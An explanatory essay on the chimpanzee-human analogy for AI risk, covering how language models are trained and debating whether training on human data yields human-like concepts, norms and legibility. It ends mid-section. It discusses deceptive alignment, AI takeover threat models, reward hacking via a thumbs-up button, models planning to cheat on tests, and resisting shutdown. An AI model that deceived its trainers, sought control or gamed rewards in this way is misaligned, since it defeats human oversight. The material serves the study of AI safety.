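# Training on Human Data and the Chimpanzee-Human Comparison

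## The chimpanzee comparison and how AI learns from human data

The chimpanzee comparison is an argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Humans are smarter than chimpanzees and now largely decide what becomes of them. The argument is that an AI smarter than humans could come to decide what becomes of humans. Writers who warn about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, have drawn this kind of parallel since at least 2008.

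A common reply to the chimpanzee comparison is that humans did not get their ideas from chimpanzees, whereas today's AI learns from an enormous body of text that people wrote. According to this reply, AI therefore picks up human ideas and standards of conduct, and it reasons in ways that people can read. The strength of this reply depends on what a model learns from people and what it gets elsewhere.

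### The argument in premises

The best-known version of the comparison uses gorillas. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom attributes human dominance to capabilities that other animals' brains lack. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and Bostrom expects humanity to depend on a superintelligence in the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and one of the most prominent people warning of human extinction, uses chimpanzees instead. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he asks anyone who thinks superhuman intelligence is impossible why the same reasoning does not rule out the human lead over chimpanzees. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, complains that podcast guests still make the comparison.

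No single author sets the argument out in full, but the steps are roughly these:

1. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees, and they owe that control to intelligence.
2. The lead in intelligence that brought this about was modest.
3. AI could come to lead humans by as much, or by more.
4. Such an AI would be as foreign to humans as humans are to chimpanzees. People could not follow its methods or work out its aims, and could not count on it to share their norms.
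5. So AI could gain control over humans, who would have little chance of predicting or correcting what it did next.

"Modest" in premise 2 describes the biological difference between chimpanzees and humans. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, which is a small difference by biological standards, but the practical consequences were enormous. Proponents can therefore call the biological difference modest while also stressing how large the gap in intelligence is. *My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky, 2008) places the village idiot and Einstein almost together on a scale of intelligence, with the chimpanzee far below them.

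Premises 1 to 3 are about power, and critics have challenged them directly. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post, points out that leopards often kill chimpanzees, which are presumably smarter, so humans may be the only example of intelligence bringing dominance. Brock objects that the gorilla comparison illustrates helplessness without identifying the capacities that would produce it. These objections are fair, but they would apply equally to an AI that had never been trained on human writing.

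The reply from human data is an objection to premise 4, which Vinding (2020) states in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* as the idea that AI's actions would be as inscrutable to people as science and politics are to chimpanzees. Vinding rejects the premise because humans already have abstract concepts for understanding other minds and chimpanzees do not, an objection that does not depend on training data. Yudkowsky illustrates the premise with the design of a modern air conditioner. Someone shown it in 1517 could not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because they would not know how the temperature of a gas relates to its pressure. Yudkowsky considers the gap between humans and chimpanzees similar but much larger.

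The person in 1517 would be baffled by the method but would understand the aim, since everyone knows what it is to want a cool room. Premise 4 therefore combines several kinds of foreignness, and an AI could have one without the others. The conclusion also depends less on this premise than it may appear to. An AI with thoroughly human ideas and motives could still take control, as people have often taken control of other people. Foreignness would make a takeover harder to foresee and leave people with no reason to expect decent treatment afterwards.

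### Pretraining: predicting what people wrote

A commenter under *Are We Their Chimps?*, another forum post, noted that humans share about 98% of their DNA with chimpanzees and asked what percentage of a superintelligence's training data will come from humans. The commenter answered that nobody knows. For present systems, the published training recipes allow a partial answer for each stage of training.

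A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. It takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The parameters start out random, so the first probabilities are worthless. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, improves them. The training program takes a real document, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and computes a number called the loss:

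loss = −ln p(true next token | the text so far)

It then shifts the parameters slightly in whatever direction would have made the loss smaller, and does this over trillions of tokens.

Suppose the words "The capital of Australia is" are followed by "Canberra" in seven documents out of ten and by "Sydney", which is wrong, in the other three. A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.3 has a loss of 0.36 when Canberra comes next and 1.20 when Sydney does, for an average of 0.61. A model that gives Canberra 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 has almost no loss on the correct documents but 4.61 on each wrong one, for an average of 1.39. Training therefore pushes the model towards 0.7 and 0.3, which match how often people write each answer, including the wrong one.

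However, a real model sees more than five words. An atlas and a careless quiz answer differ in many ways, and the loss falls further if the model can tell from the context which kind of writer produced the text. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a 2023 essay by Yudkowsky, builds on this by arguing that a mind that can guess which errors you will make need not be prone to them itself.

For example, *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence made six models. The largest was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and writing in many languages. Pretraining used most of the computing power and gave the model most of its knowledge. The team then continued the same prediction task on about 1.9 trillion tokens chosen more carefully, including longer documents and records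 of AI agents at work.

Around 10 trillion tokens of the K2 pretraining data were synthetic, meaning that other models wrote them. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, for which they and their partners generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text. Developers use synthetic text because the supply of good human text no longer keeps pace with computing power, as *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) explains. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) treats machine-written text as the latest step in the history of pretraining data, after developers had gathered most of the web that their software could reach.

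These figures weaken the reply less than they seem to, because much synthetic text still comes indirectly from people. It is a rewording of something a person wrote, produced by a model that was itself trained on human data. Even the models in *It's All Training* (2026), which were trained only on machine-written text, depend on human writing, since that text derives from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. It is reasonable to worry that rewording loses something from the original. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* found that its synthetic text kept the statistical spread of the human original and did not narrow to a few typical outputs. However, the method was designed to achieve this, and the largest model in the experiments had only 2 billion parameters. The reply is harder to defend for text with no human original, such as reasoning that a model generated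 on its own.

A model trained entirely on human text can still have features that don't come from people. The text determines what the model learns to predict, but not how it makes the predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares this with evolution, which shaped human brains for reproduction even though people don't think about reproduction when they do arithmetic. The post cites Anthropic's research on how Claude, the company's model, predicts the end of a line on a page. Claude tracks its position using spiral curves in a six-dimensional space, a method no writer taught it. The post adds that human neurons probably do things just as odd. A model also doesn't live through the experiences behind the text. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a web supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds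 It, Everyone Dies*, that love and friendship evolved among hunter-gatherers who had to cooperate, compete and find mates, and that AI training contains nothing similar.

### Post-training: examples and ratings

A freshly pretrained model can continue a text but is little use as an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes it as a model that has a great deal of knowledge but can do almost nothing with it on command. Post-training, the later stages of training, turns it into an assistant or an agent.

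Developers usually begin by showing the model example requests paired with good answers and training it to predict the answers, much as in pretraining. People once wrote many of these examples by hand. The K2 Team put this step last and used about 330 billion tokens of examples for its largest model, far more than any staff of annotators could write.

Human ratings come next in the textbook sequence. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains the procedure. The model produces several answers to the same request, and people pick the one they find more helpful or accurate. A separate network, the reward model, learns from thousands of such choices to predict which answer people would prefer. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, then makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds that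 developers usually include a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model. In its simplest form, training maximises the average of

r(answer) − β · ln( p_new(answer) / p_old(answer) )

where r is the reward model's score, p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the current and the earlier model give to the answer, and β sets how strict the penalty is. With a large β the model stays close to the one that learned from text.

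So at this stage, people judge answers that the model writes. The method works well for its purpose. Raters preferred InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, to much larger models without the training. But people are becoming less involved in this stage too. An AI judge can replace the raters, which is cheaper but, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns, may pass on the judge's biases. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers who want a model for reasoning or agent work often skip preference ratings entirely.

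### Post-training: rewards from automatic checks

Instead, they use a verifiable reward, a score from an automatic check. The model tries a task many times, and a program tests each result, for example by checking whether the software runs or the number matches the correct answer. If two attempts out of eight pass, the update makes the text of those two more likely and the text of the other six less likely. The K2 Team trained five copies of its largest model this way, one each for search, office-style knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer when appropriate, and then merged them into one model.

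People still choose the tasks and design the checks, but the model produces the attempts, and the best one may be something no person has ever tried. This is the biggest difference from pretraining, where the right answer was by definition what somebody had written.

The break is only partial. *What Broke & Why* stresses that reinforcement learning reshapes the attempts a model already makes and cannot strengthen one that it never makes. The human-derived model is therefore the starting point for everything that develops later. Each update also changes which attempts the model makes next, so after many rounds it may have moved far from that starting point. How far depends on how long developers continue training, and will differ between models.

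### Three claims inside one reply

The reply that AI will be like us because it learned from us combines three claims that can each be true or false independently, though people tend to state it as a single idea.

- AI inherits human concepts. It divides up the world roughly as people do, and has something close to the human idea of a promise.
- AI inherits human norms. Its conduct follows standards that people hold, so it tends to keep the promise.
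- AI inherits legibility. People can understand and predict what it is thinking and why it acts, for example by reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

A system can understand a concept without adopting the norms attached to it, just as a swindler can understand honesty very well. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that human data help, but concedes that a system can know what "helpfulness" means without caring about it. Norms do depend on concepts, however. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that humans and AI systems must share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. Legibility is separate from both concepts and norms. A model can write out in plain English its plan to cheat on a test, and another might behave well for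 reasons that nobody can extract from it.

Each stage of training affects these claims differently. Pretraining is the main source of any shared concepts, while training on examples and ratings is the most direct attempt to instil norms. Rewarding a model only for its final answer does nothing to keep its reasoning readable.

Two questions apply to all three claims. One is whether there is an imitation ceiling, a limit that stops a system trained to copy people from outperforming them. If there is, premise 3 fails for any AI that only imitates. Developers might then get past the ceiling with other kinds of training, and the AI that the comparison warns about would be the one that learned least from human examples. The other question is about manipulation, which means changing what people believe or do by bypassing or exploiting their judgement instead of giving them honest reasons. The training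 data includes what people have written about what frightens and flatters them, whereas humans had no such record from chimpanzees.

The inheritance view, which Carlsmith defends with reservations, is that because a model acquires human concepts so early in training, it is more likely to end up with motives built from them. Yudkowsky and Soares take the opposing view, prediction without likeness, in *If AIs are trained on human data*. They grant that human text makes human concepts more salient to an AI but deny that this helps much. Others accept that present models are fairly human-like but expect the likeness to last only as long as imitation does, and so to fade as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training. A fourth view is that the likeness itself is dangerous, because a system that models people closely enough to resemble them can also manipulate them.

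## The case that AI inherits human concepts, norms and readability

People who expect AI to resemble humans usually begin by noting that a model is pretrained on human text before anyone tries to shape its conduct. A model could hardly predict an apology or a courtroom transcript without some grasp of what lying is.

### Concepts come before motives

Carlsmith builds on this order in his essay of November 2025. When developers start to reward honest answers, the model already has a concept of honesty for the reward to work on, so its eventual motives are more likely to use that concept. He contrasts this with human evolution, in which natural selection favours genes that leave more copies in later generations, which biologists measure as inclusive genetic fitness. Hardly anyone wants to spread their genes for its own sake. People want sex and good food, and they use condoms to have sex without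 conceiving.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat human evolution as a warning that a training process rarely produces a mind that wants what the process selected for. Carlsmith replies that early humans could not have wanted genetic fitness, because nobody had the concept until recently. Selection could work only through cruder desires that happened to correlate with having children. Developers who want an honest AI do not face that obstacle, because a model trained on human data can learn the concept of honesty.

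A commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubts that learning a concept early makes much difference. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 20,000 years to read nonstop. The commenter argues that with that much data, a model would replace any quickly learned concept with one that predicted text slightly better, however slowly it learned the new one. That may well be true, but it weakens Carlsmith's argument only a little. The concept that best predicts how people use the word "honest" should be close to the human one, and Carlsmith only needs the model to have it when post-training begins. It is harder to know whether post-training then motivates the model towards honesty or towards something close to it, such as whatever raters take for honesty.

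His claim is also narrower than it sounds, because he calls a motive "human-like" if it uses human concepts, whether or not any human has ever had it. An AI that cared only about making paperclips would have a human-like motive if it meant by "paperclip" what people mean. So the argument from early concepts implies that an AI can have human norms, but post-training still has to supply them.

Carlsmith thinks post-training has done this fairly well so far. Simple methods based on human ratings produced assistants that mostly behave well, and the good behaviour carries over reasonably well to requests unlike the ones in training. He complains that pessimists count the failures, such as the erratic "Sydney" persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, but ignore how few there have been. This is a fair point about evidence, because if a failure raises the estimate of danger, its absence has to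 lower it. How much it lowers the estimate depends on what each side expected beforehand, and another commenter replies that Yudkowsky and Soares never expected bad behaviour to show up this early.

*alignment is proven tractable* (2026) points out that most older writing on AI risk assumed that nobody could convey to a computer what they meant or valued. Language models removed that difficulty. The post warns that being able to work on a problem is not the same as having solved it.

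Viteri's *Nature < Nurture for AIs* argues from shared concepts to shared values. Accurate image classifiers tend to develop the same internal detectors for curves, which suggests that competent systems converge on similar concepts. Viteri argues that values are made of concepts, so the pressure that produces similar concepts may also push capable minds towards similar values. This step is weak, since two people can share every relevant concept and still want opposite things. Viteri also concedes that models fresh from pretraining are "pretty alien", and expects most of the pressure towards good values to come after AI can destroy people. In Viteri's view, researchers have to act as good parents in the meantime.

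### Gradient descent, genes and upbringing

A second weakness of the comparison with evolution concerns mechanism. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) describe this weakness in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, replying to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They founded the AI company Mechanize and begin by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer.

Natural selection can change only the genome. The genome guides the growth of a brain, the brain learns for decades, and behaviour is the result of both. A genome holds far less information than a brain, and nothing a person learns gets written back into it. Selection therefore has only a coarse influence on any particular motive. Gradient descent directly adjusts all of a model's parameters to reduce the loss, including those that store what the model has learned.

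Barnett and colleagues liken evolution to training a program that in turn trains a network. It would be unsurprising if a network trained this indirectly had quirks that were hard to foresee from the original goal. They argue that we can infer little from such quirks about a network that developers train themselves, with data and an objective they know.

Barnett and colleagues think a brain's learning is a better parallel for AI training, because both alter the connections that produce behaviour. Someone who grows up in a culture where everybody considers lending at interest immoral will very probably come to agree. Barnett and colleagues offer this as a counterexample to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that you don't get what you train for.

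Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* had already rejected a related inference from the analogy. Some writers argue that because evolution slowly built the human brain, and human learning then advanced much faster than evolution, training could likewise build something inside an AI that improves much faster than the training itself. Pope's essay won a $50,000 first prize from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in September 2023, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*.

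*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, gives the usual reply. The pessimist admits that gradient descent and natural selection differ but thinks the differences don't matter, because evolution is the only known case of an outer search producing a general intelligence. That is a reason to take the case seriously, but nobody can tell from one case which features of evolution were responsible for the result. An obvious candidate is that evolution shapes minds only indirectly, through the genome.

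### Pope and Belrose on control

The comparison with upbringing also appeared earlier, in *AI is easy to control* (2023), an essay by Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose that put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes (2023) quotes and disputes its main claims in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

Pope and Belrose argue that developers should be able to instill values in AI because parents usually succeed with children using much cruder tools. Parents cannot adjust a child's brain directly and have to rely on role models, rewards and punishments, yet most people absorb the values of their culture and turn out reasonably kind. Developers can adjust a network directly, control everything it takes in, and rerun an experiment from the same saved state as often as they like.

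They call an AI a "white box" for this reason, and the phrase has caused confusion because it suggests that people can see why a model does what it does. Pope, replying to a critic under *quick takes on ai is easy to control*, says it refers to optimising the network directly, which works even for someone with no idea how the network functions. Byrnes illustrates how little understanding this may involve. If a model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades of work to find a satisfying explanation of why it didn't answer "banana". The white-box argument is therefore about shaping AI and doesn't support the claim that AI is legible.

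Byrnes also thinks Pope and Belrose overstate parents' influence. In his view, children become kind mainly because they are born with drives to fit in, to imitate people they admire and to care about others. He finds the idea that adults shape children into kind people almost as absurd as the idea that adults give them four-chambered hearts. He guesses that the drives behind compassion would fit into a few hundred lines of code, but nobody knows what the code is. Human ratings don't recover it, because they capture what adults prefer rather than the instincts those adults started with.

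This objection applies equally to the moneylending example. The child who learns to disapprove of charging interest already wants the approval of the people teaching it. Barnett and colleagues can answer that gradient descent doesn't require such a desire, because it changes the network regardless of its goals. But then their argument depends on gradient descent, and the comparison with upbringing adds little.

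Sam Marks, commenting under Byrnes's post, grants much of what Pope and Belrose say, including that evolution is a misleading guide and that AI should be able to imitate human value judgements faithfully. But he worries that different motives can earn the same rewards. Suppose a model knows that users have a thumbs-up button, and that in training they press it exactly when they are happy. A model that cares about happy users and a model that cares about the button would then earn identical rewards. Gradient descent can adjust every parameter, but those rewards would not steer it towards one model over the other. Pope and Belrose could reply that caring about happy users is more natural for a model full of human concepts. Marks isn't sure, because both motives seem simple for a model that knows enough about the world.

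Byrnes's largest disagreement with Pope and Belrose is about which AI systems their essay's arguments cover. A pretrained language model outputs the text it predicts without any separate desire to imitate, whereas people imitate others because of desires that past rewards have shaped. Byrnes expects the most powerful future AI to work more like a brain, learning constantly and acting on desires that are distinct from its predictions. He asked Pope and Belrose to disavow the essay if that happened. Belrose refused, arguing that the essay's arguments hold wherever developers can optimise a network directly. Both have a point. Developers would still have direct access to the parameters of a system that learned differently, but the good record of language models would be much weaker evidence about that system.

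### Why a good imitation would not wipe out humanity

Pope and Belrose also claim that gradient descent would break up a secret murder plot inside a model, because the circuits behind it could do something more useful. Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind develop a similar idea for systems that learn only by imitation. The main argument of Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, is short:

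1. An advanced system that learns to imitate humans will probably imitate them well.
2. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
3. Very few humans who had such control would accept human extinction.
4. A system that took total control and then let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation of a human.
5. So an advanced imitator would very probably not do this.

Most of the dispute is about whether the system would imitate well in the situations that matter. Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that it might not, three of which bear closely on likeness.

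David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "achieve this as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "achieve this as a human would", so an imitator might learn it instead. The best way to achieve almost anything could involve seizing control of the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that no person in the data behaves like that, even when trying very hard. A system clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human effort from perfect planning.

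In a 2023 post, Yudkowsky argued that a system able to simulate a person planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this but deny that the system would carry out the plans. For instance, a planning routine might work out which emails would get a computer factory built, but no computers would be made unless somebody sent those emails.

Cohen and Hutter also consider deceptive alignment, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. A planner inside the network might imitate humans during training only so that it could pursue its own goal after release. Cohen and Hutter point out that the planner's only useful job in training would be to approve the output of the part that does the imitating. A component that always answered "yes" would do this equally well, so training should put the planner's parameters to better use. They admit that this argument is not conclusive,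 since it depends partly on how the network is built.

Even if all the replies succeed, the conclusion only concerns extinction, so it doesn't rule out an AI that faithfully imitates a swindler or a tyrant. Part of the reassurance also comes from human weakness, since people have never taken total control partly because nobody has been able to. That protection would shrink if imitators could outdo the people they copy.

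Cohen and Hutter exclude reinforcement learning from the argument. Developers who use it train a system to be as competent as possible, and they train it to resemble a person only if they also reward that resemblance. Cohen and Hutter consider such systems, and other long-term planners, far more dangerous than imitators, and they ask regulators to restrict them while treating imitators separately.

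How well the argument applies to today's models depends on how they were trained. It applies to a model that has only been pretrained, and mostly applies to one that has then learned from worked examples. It still partly applies after training on human ratings if the penalty for drift is strict, but it gives no assurance once developers train with verifiable rewards.

### Whether a safe AI has to be human-like

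Carlsmith relies less on AIs resembling humans than his argument about concepts might suggest. He thinks it quite plausible that a proper understanding of current models would reveal strange motives, and that stronger models will have them too. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how bad that would be.

Their fear makes most sense for an AI that relies on consequentialist search, which means choosing the actions that best achieve a wanted outcome. If such an AI had great power and a slightly wrong picture of a good future, it could create one that people would consider worthless. Carlsmith would accept that this could happen even if the AI had human concepts. His solution is to build AI that follows instructions and refuses to take certain kinds of action, such as resisting shutdown. He thinks such refusals can hold even if the AI is somewhat strange.

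He imagines two AIs. One refuses to lie because it values honesty. The other values "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The difference leads to catastrophe only if it shows up in a situation where the AI could seize power and the AI then does so. Two honest people may also disagree about far-fetched cases without either becoming dangerous. An image classifier can mistake a doctored picture of a gorilla for a school bus, which no person would do, and still sort ordinary photographs well enough to be useful.

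When Joe Carlsmith gave a talk on the essay in December 2025, an audience member objected that a more capable AI may search through a huge range of unusual options, where slightly different concepts give different answers. Carlsmith agreed that intense search makes the problem more frightening. He hopes that refusal can act as a filter, so that the AI rejects dishonest actions without searching for the most honest one conceivable. That would make the outcome depend less on the exact details of the AI's concept of honesty, though an AI pursuing a distant goal might still look for a harmful route that the filter misses.

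In the talk he suggested that human-like characters may be the default, given how much human text goes into a model, but he does not assume this is good. Developers test, retrain and shut down AI in ways that would be wrong to impose on a person, and a human-like character might react as a person would. He still regards superintelligence with strange, poorly understood drives as extremely dangerous, and wants researchers to find a way to avoid building it.

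### What the view predicts

Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no observation could refute. The inheritance view should face the same test. A friendly chatbot is weak evidence for it, because Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that companies can train a model to act friendly. Other predictions of the inheritance view are more likely to fail if it is wrong, so they test it better.

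- Models should have recognisable human concepts before post-training begins. Carlsmith thinks that research into their internal workings often finds such concepts, but he warns of serious selection effects. Researchers may simply notice the features they can name.
- Data should matter more than design. Viteri expects GPT-3 and a network of an older type to behave in much the same way if both predict text equally well.
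- A modest amount of training in good conduct should carry over to unfamiliar situations, including those in which an AI could gain power by misbehaving. Good conduct that stops at the edge of the training examples would count heavily against the view.
- Misbehaviour should mostly serve goals that people recognise. Carlsmith names an observation that would change his mind: an AI that concludes it is alien to humans, prefers a world they would find worthless, and schemes to bring that world about. He knew of no such case in December 2025.
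- Knowledge of human writing should help people predict what a model will do. Viteri says that the best way to guess what a model will say about ancient Rome is to read about ancient Rome, which beats studying its parameters. If the view is right about legibility, something similar should hold for a model's plans and reasons.
- More reinforcement learning should weaken the likeness if it comes from imitation, as Cohen and Hutter's argument implies. Pope, Belrose and Barnett and colleagues put more trust in direct control over the network, so they should expect good conduct to last through long training on rewards, provided that the rewards favour it.

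## The case that learning from people does not make a mind human

Yudkowsky and Byrnes both expect a superintelligence to be unlike a person, even if its developers start from human text, but their reasons conflict. Yudkowsky argues that predicting people is a different task from being one, so a language model was never a copy of a human. Byrnes thinks that today's models largely copy people and are fairly mild as a result. He expects the likeness to disappear because he thinks that copying people cannot produce a superintelligence, and that the method that can will make AI ruthless unless somebody finds a way to prevent it.

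### Predicting a page can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky wrote *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* to answer people who think that learning from human text imposes an imitation ceiling. He uses "GPT", the name of OpenAI's language models, to mean any text predictor. One of his examples is a web page that lists numbers, each followed by its two prime factors.

Suppose a line on this page reads 8,633, 89, 97. Its author only had to choose two primes and multiply them. A model reading from left to right has to predict 89 after seeing only 8,633. The smaller factor must be one of the 24 primes below 93, which is roughly the square root of 8,633. A model that has learned the layout but can't factor might give each of these primes the same probability. If each number counts as one token, its loss on 89 is ln 24, or about 3.18. A model that can factor has a loss close to zero. The simplest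 way to factor 8,633 is to divide it by each prime in turn, which takes 24 divisions to reach 89, while the author needed only one multiplication.

Whoever wrote the page knew the primes first and wrote them last, so a model has to factor 8,633 to predict them, while the writer only had to multiply. If the line began with 89 and 97, the model could predict 8,633 by multiplying too. Plenty of ordinary text comes in the harder order. A scientific paper describes an experiment and then gives results that its authors read off their instruments. A news story reports events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. In both cases, a model that could predict the results or events would have a lower loss. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a post in the newsletter AGI Friday, makes the same argument against the idea that such models can't exceed human ability, and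 its author admits to having long been confused about the point.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples shows why he objects to the word "imitator". A hash function turns any text into a string of characters. Computing the string is easy, but working back from the string to the text is practically impossible. Suppose a page lists such strings, each followed by the text it came from. A forger could make up a text, compute its string and write the string first, and nobody could tell the result from a real page. Someone who had to predict each text on the real page from the string before it would need to break the hash function. Passing for a human writer is therefore easier than predicting what a particular human wrote, and pretraining rewards prediction.

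Yudkowsky imagines a mind that knows you well enough to tell which mistakes you will make. If it became an actress and played you, it would make your mistakes at the right moments without being as error-prone as you are. In another of his examples, someone who has to invent nonsense words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". A mind far beyond GPT-4, having heard the first three words and read everything the speaker ever posted online, gives "mongo" a 20% probability of coming next. That mind could play the speaker very well while being smarter than the speaker.

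On this view, a model's friendly conversation is evidence about the characters it can play, but little evidence about the system that plays them. This weakens the case that AI inherits people's norms and legibility. It weakens the case for shared concepts much less, since an actress has to understand what her character means by a promise.

### Whether a harder task makes a stranger mind

Yudkowsky's examples support the claim that training on prediction keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level. Hardly anyone who commented on the essay disputes this, and some of his sharpest critics say it is clearly true. But a model may never acquire every ability that training would reward. One sceptic in the discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* saw no reason to think that existing designs, with a realistic size and amount of data, could ever predict that well. The fairer reading,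 which another commenter gave in reply, is that Yudkowsky was rebutting people who call superhuman ability impossible for such models, not forecasting that it would arrive. Experiments and formal results are needed to show how far imitation can go in practice.

Yudkowsky ends the essay with a second, much more controversial conclusion. He would be surprised if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do, because the training task is "different from and harder than the task of being a human".

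One commenter objects that human brains also constantly predict what we will see and hear. Doing this perfectly would be as hard as predicting all the text on the internet, since both would require understanding nearly everything. The commenter had a friend who analysed data from the particle collider that detected the Higgs boson, which required a human brain to predict the combined results of an enormous number of collisions. Astral Codex Ten describes the theory behind this objection, predictive coding, according to which the brain learns by predicting its next sensation and adjusting its connections when it is wrong. If the theory is right, people and language models learn in a broadly similar way, and we can't tell from the training task alone how differently they think.

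A second objection is that we can infer little about a system from the difficulty of a task it is nowhere near solving. In one version of rock paper scissors, you could see your opponent's move in advance, but in a code that nobody can break. Perfect play would be extremely hard because it would require breaking the code, but a program that wins a third of its games has learned nothing beyond guessing.

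Real models also have limited computing power, and copying the human process may be the way to predict it that takes the least computation. If you always make the same slip when you carry a digit, a model can predict the slip by doing the sum the way you do. Random slips are about as hard to predict as lottery numbers, so a model with finite resources would do better to give up on them. The same goes for "mongo". Yudkowsky's example is logically sound, but the mind it describes is so powerful that the example may be a poor guide to any system people could build.

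Another commenter distinguishes between a model reasoning in order to predict what a person would say and a model reasoning by predicting what a person would say. One test is to compare a model's direct forecast of a news event with the forecast it reaches by predicting what a careful person would write while thinking the event through step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from human reasoning steps that it has learned to reproduce. The commenter agrees with Yudkowsky that a nearly perfect predictor would have little use for these steps, but treats the question as empirical because AI could transform the world long before it was nearly perfect.

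Yudkowsky replied that his point was that being an actual human is not enough to do what the training rewards, and that he had not meant to compare the two tasks in the abstract. This defends his first conclusion but not his second. As one reviewer of the essay pointed out, an argument that the model thinks differently from people needs the task to be different, and it hardly matters whether the task is also harder. In the factoring example, the model has to do something that the person who wrote the page did not do, but if it divided 8,633 by one prime after another, it would be using a method that children learn at school.

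A better reason to expect some difference is the breadth of the training data. GPT-4 had to predict the writing of practically everybody, whereas a person gets to know a few hundred people well. One commenter compares this to a shop's recommendation system. A human who studied a single customer closely might well choose better products for that customer, but no human could do it for a hundred million customers. We should expect a system that models everyone at once to work differently from one human mind in at least some ways. Researchers have to look inside models to find out how deep the differences go.

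An unfamiliar way of thinking is not necessarily dangerous. Cohen and Hutter reconstruct a 2008 argument in which Yudkowsky tried to connect the two. To predict very well, a system must choose what to think about, and those choices serve the goal of accurate prediction. Almost any goal is easier to reach with control over humanity, so the part of the system that directs its attention might seek control. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would have no reason to believe it could affect the outside world, because all its past choices had visible effects only inside the calculation, and the simplest explanation of that experience leaves out the rest of the world. Their reply is convincing for a system that only predicts. It is weaker when developers give a model tools and train it on the results, because its choices then have visible effects outside the calculation.

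### Human concepts and the narrow target

Yudkowsky has another reason, besides the predictor argument, for doubting that human data will make AI safe. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, he and Soares grant that such data make human concepts more salient to an AI, but they use an old joke about monkeys to explain why they don't think this helps much. A million monkeys at typewriters will not produce the complete works of Shakespeare. If you settle for the first act of *Hamlet* and replace each misspelling with the nearest real word, their chances improve astronomically, but they will still fail.

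Yudkowsky and Soares think a model's drives come from "a complex tangle of machinery" rather than a list of English words. They think this machinery already does strange things, such as putting effort into keeping psychotic users psychotic. What a more advanced AI ends up pursuing would depend on the balance among many internal forces, which could shift as the AI became smarter and its circumstances changed. Some of its drives might be loosely connected to kindness or friendship, but Yudkowsky and Soares believe that would rarely be enough, because the AI has to care about people in exactly the right way. They don't expect humans to do well even under an AI that felt something like a child's regard for its parents.

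The monkey comparison correctly shows that multiplying a tiny chance by a huge number can still leave a tiny chance. But we know that monkeys type at random and that nobody corrects them, while the two sides disagree about how likely training is to give an AI decent motives. The comparison can't settle that disagreement. Carlsmith's evidence that simple methods have produced mostly well-behaved assistants at least bears on it, though people may differ on what that evidence proves about superintelligence.

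The size of the target also depends on what people need the AI to do. Byrnes is nearly as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, and told an interviewer in 2026 that he would put the chance of doom at 90% if he had to pick a number. Yet in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) he describes a wider target than Yudkowsky does. An AI that ran the universe for ever according to its own preferences would need exactly the right ones. But an AI might instead want to hand power to some person or institution, or to arrange a long period of reflection and accept the result. Like Carlsmith's AI that refuses to do certain things, these designs would leave more room for imperfect concepts. Byrnes warns that they could still lead to a permanent dictatorship, though perhaps not to extinction. He also doubts that "the goodness of the future" is a precise scale on which an AI could score slightly too low.

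### Why Byrnes thinks copying makes models mild

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) begins by asking where abilities come from. Random actions almost never achieve anything impressive, so if an AI can found a company and run it for years, or invent a new branch of science, something must explain how it finds actions that work. Byrnes knows of only two explanations that succeed in practice.

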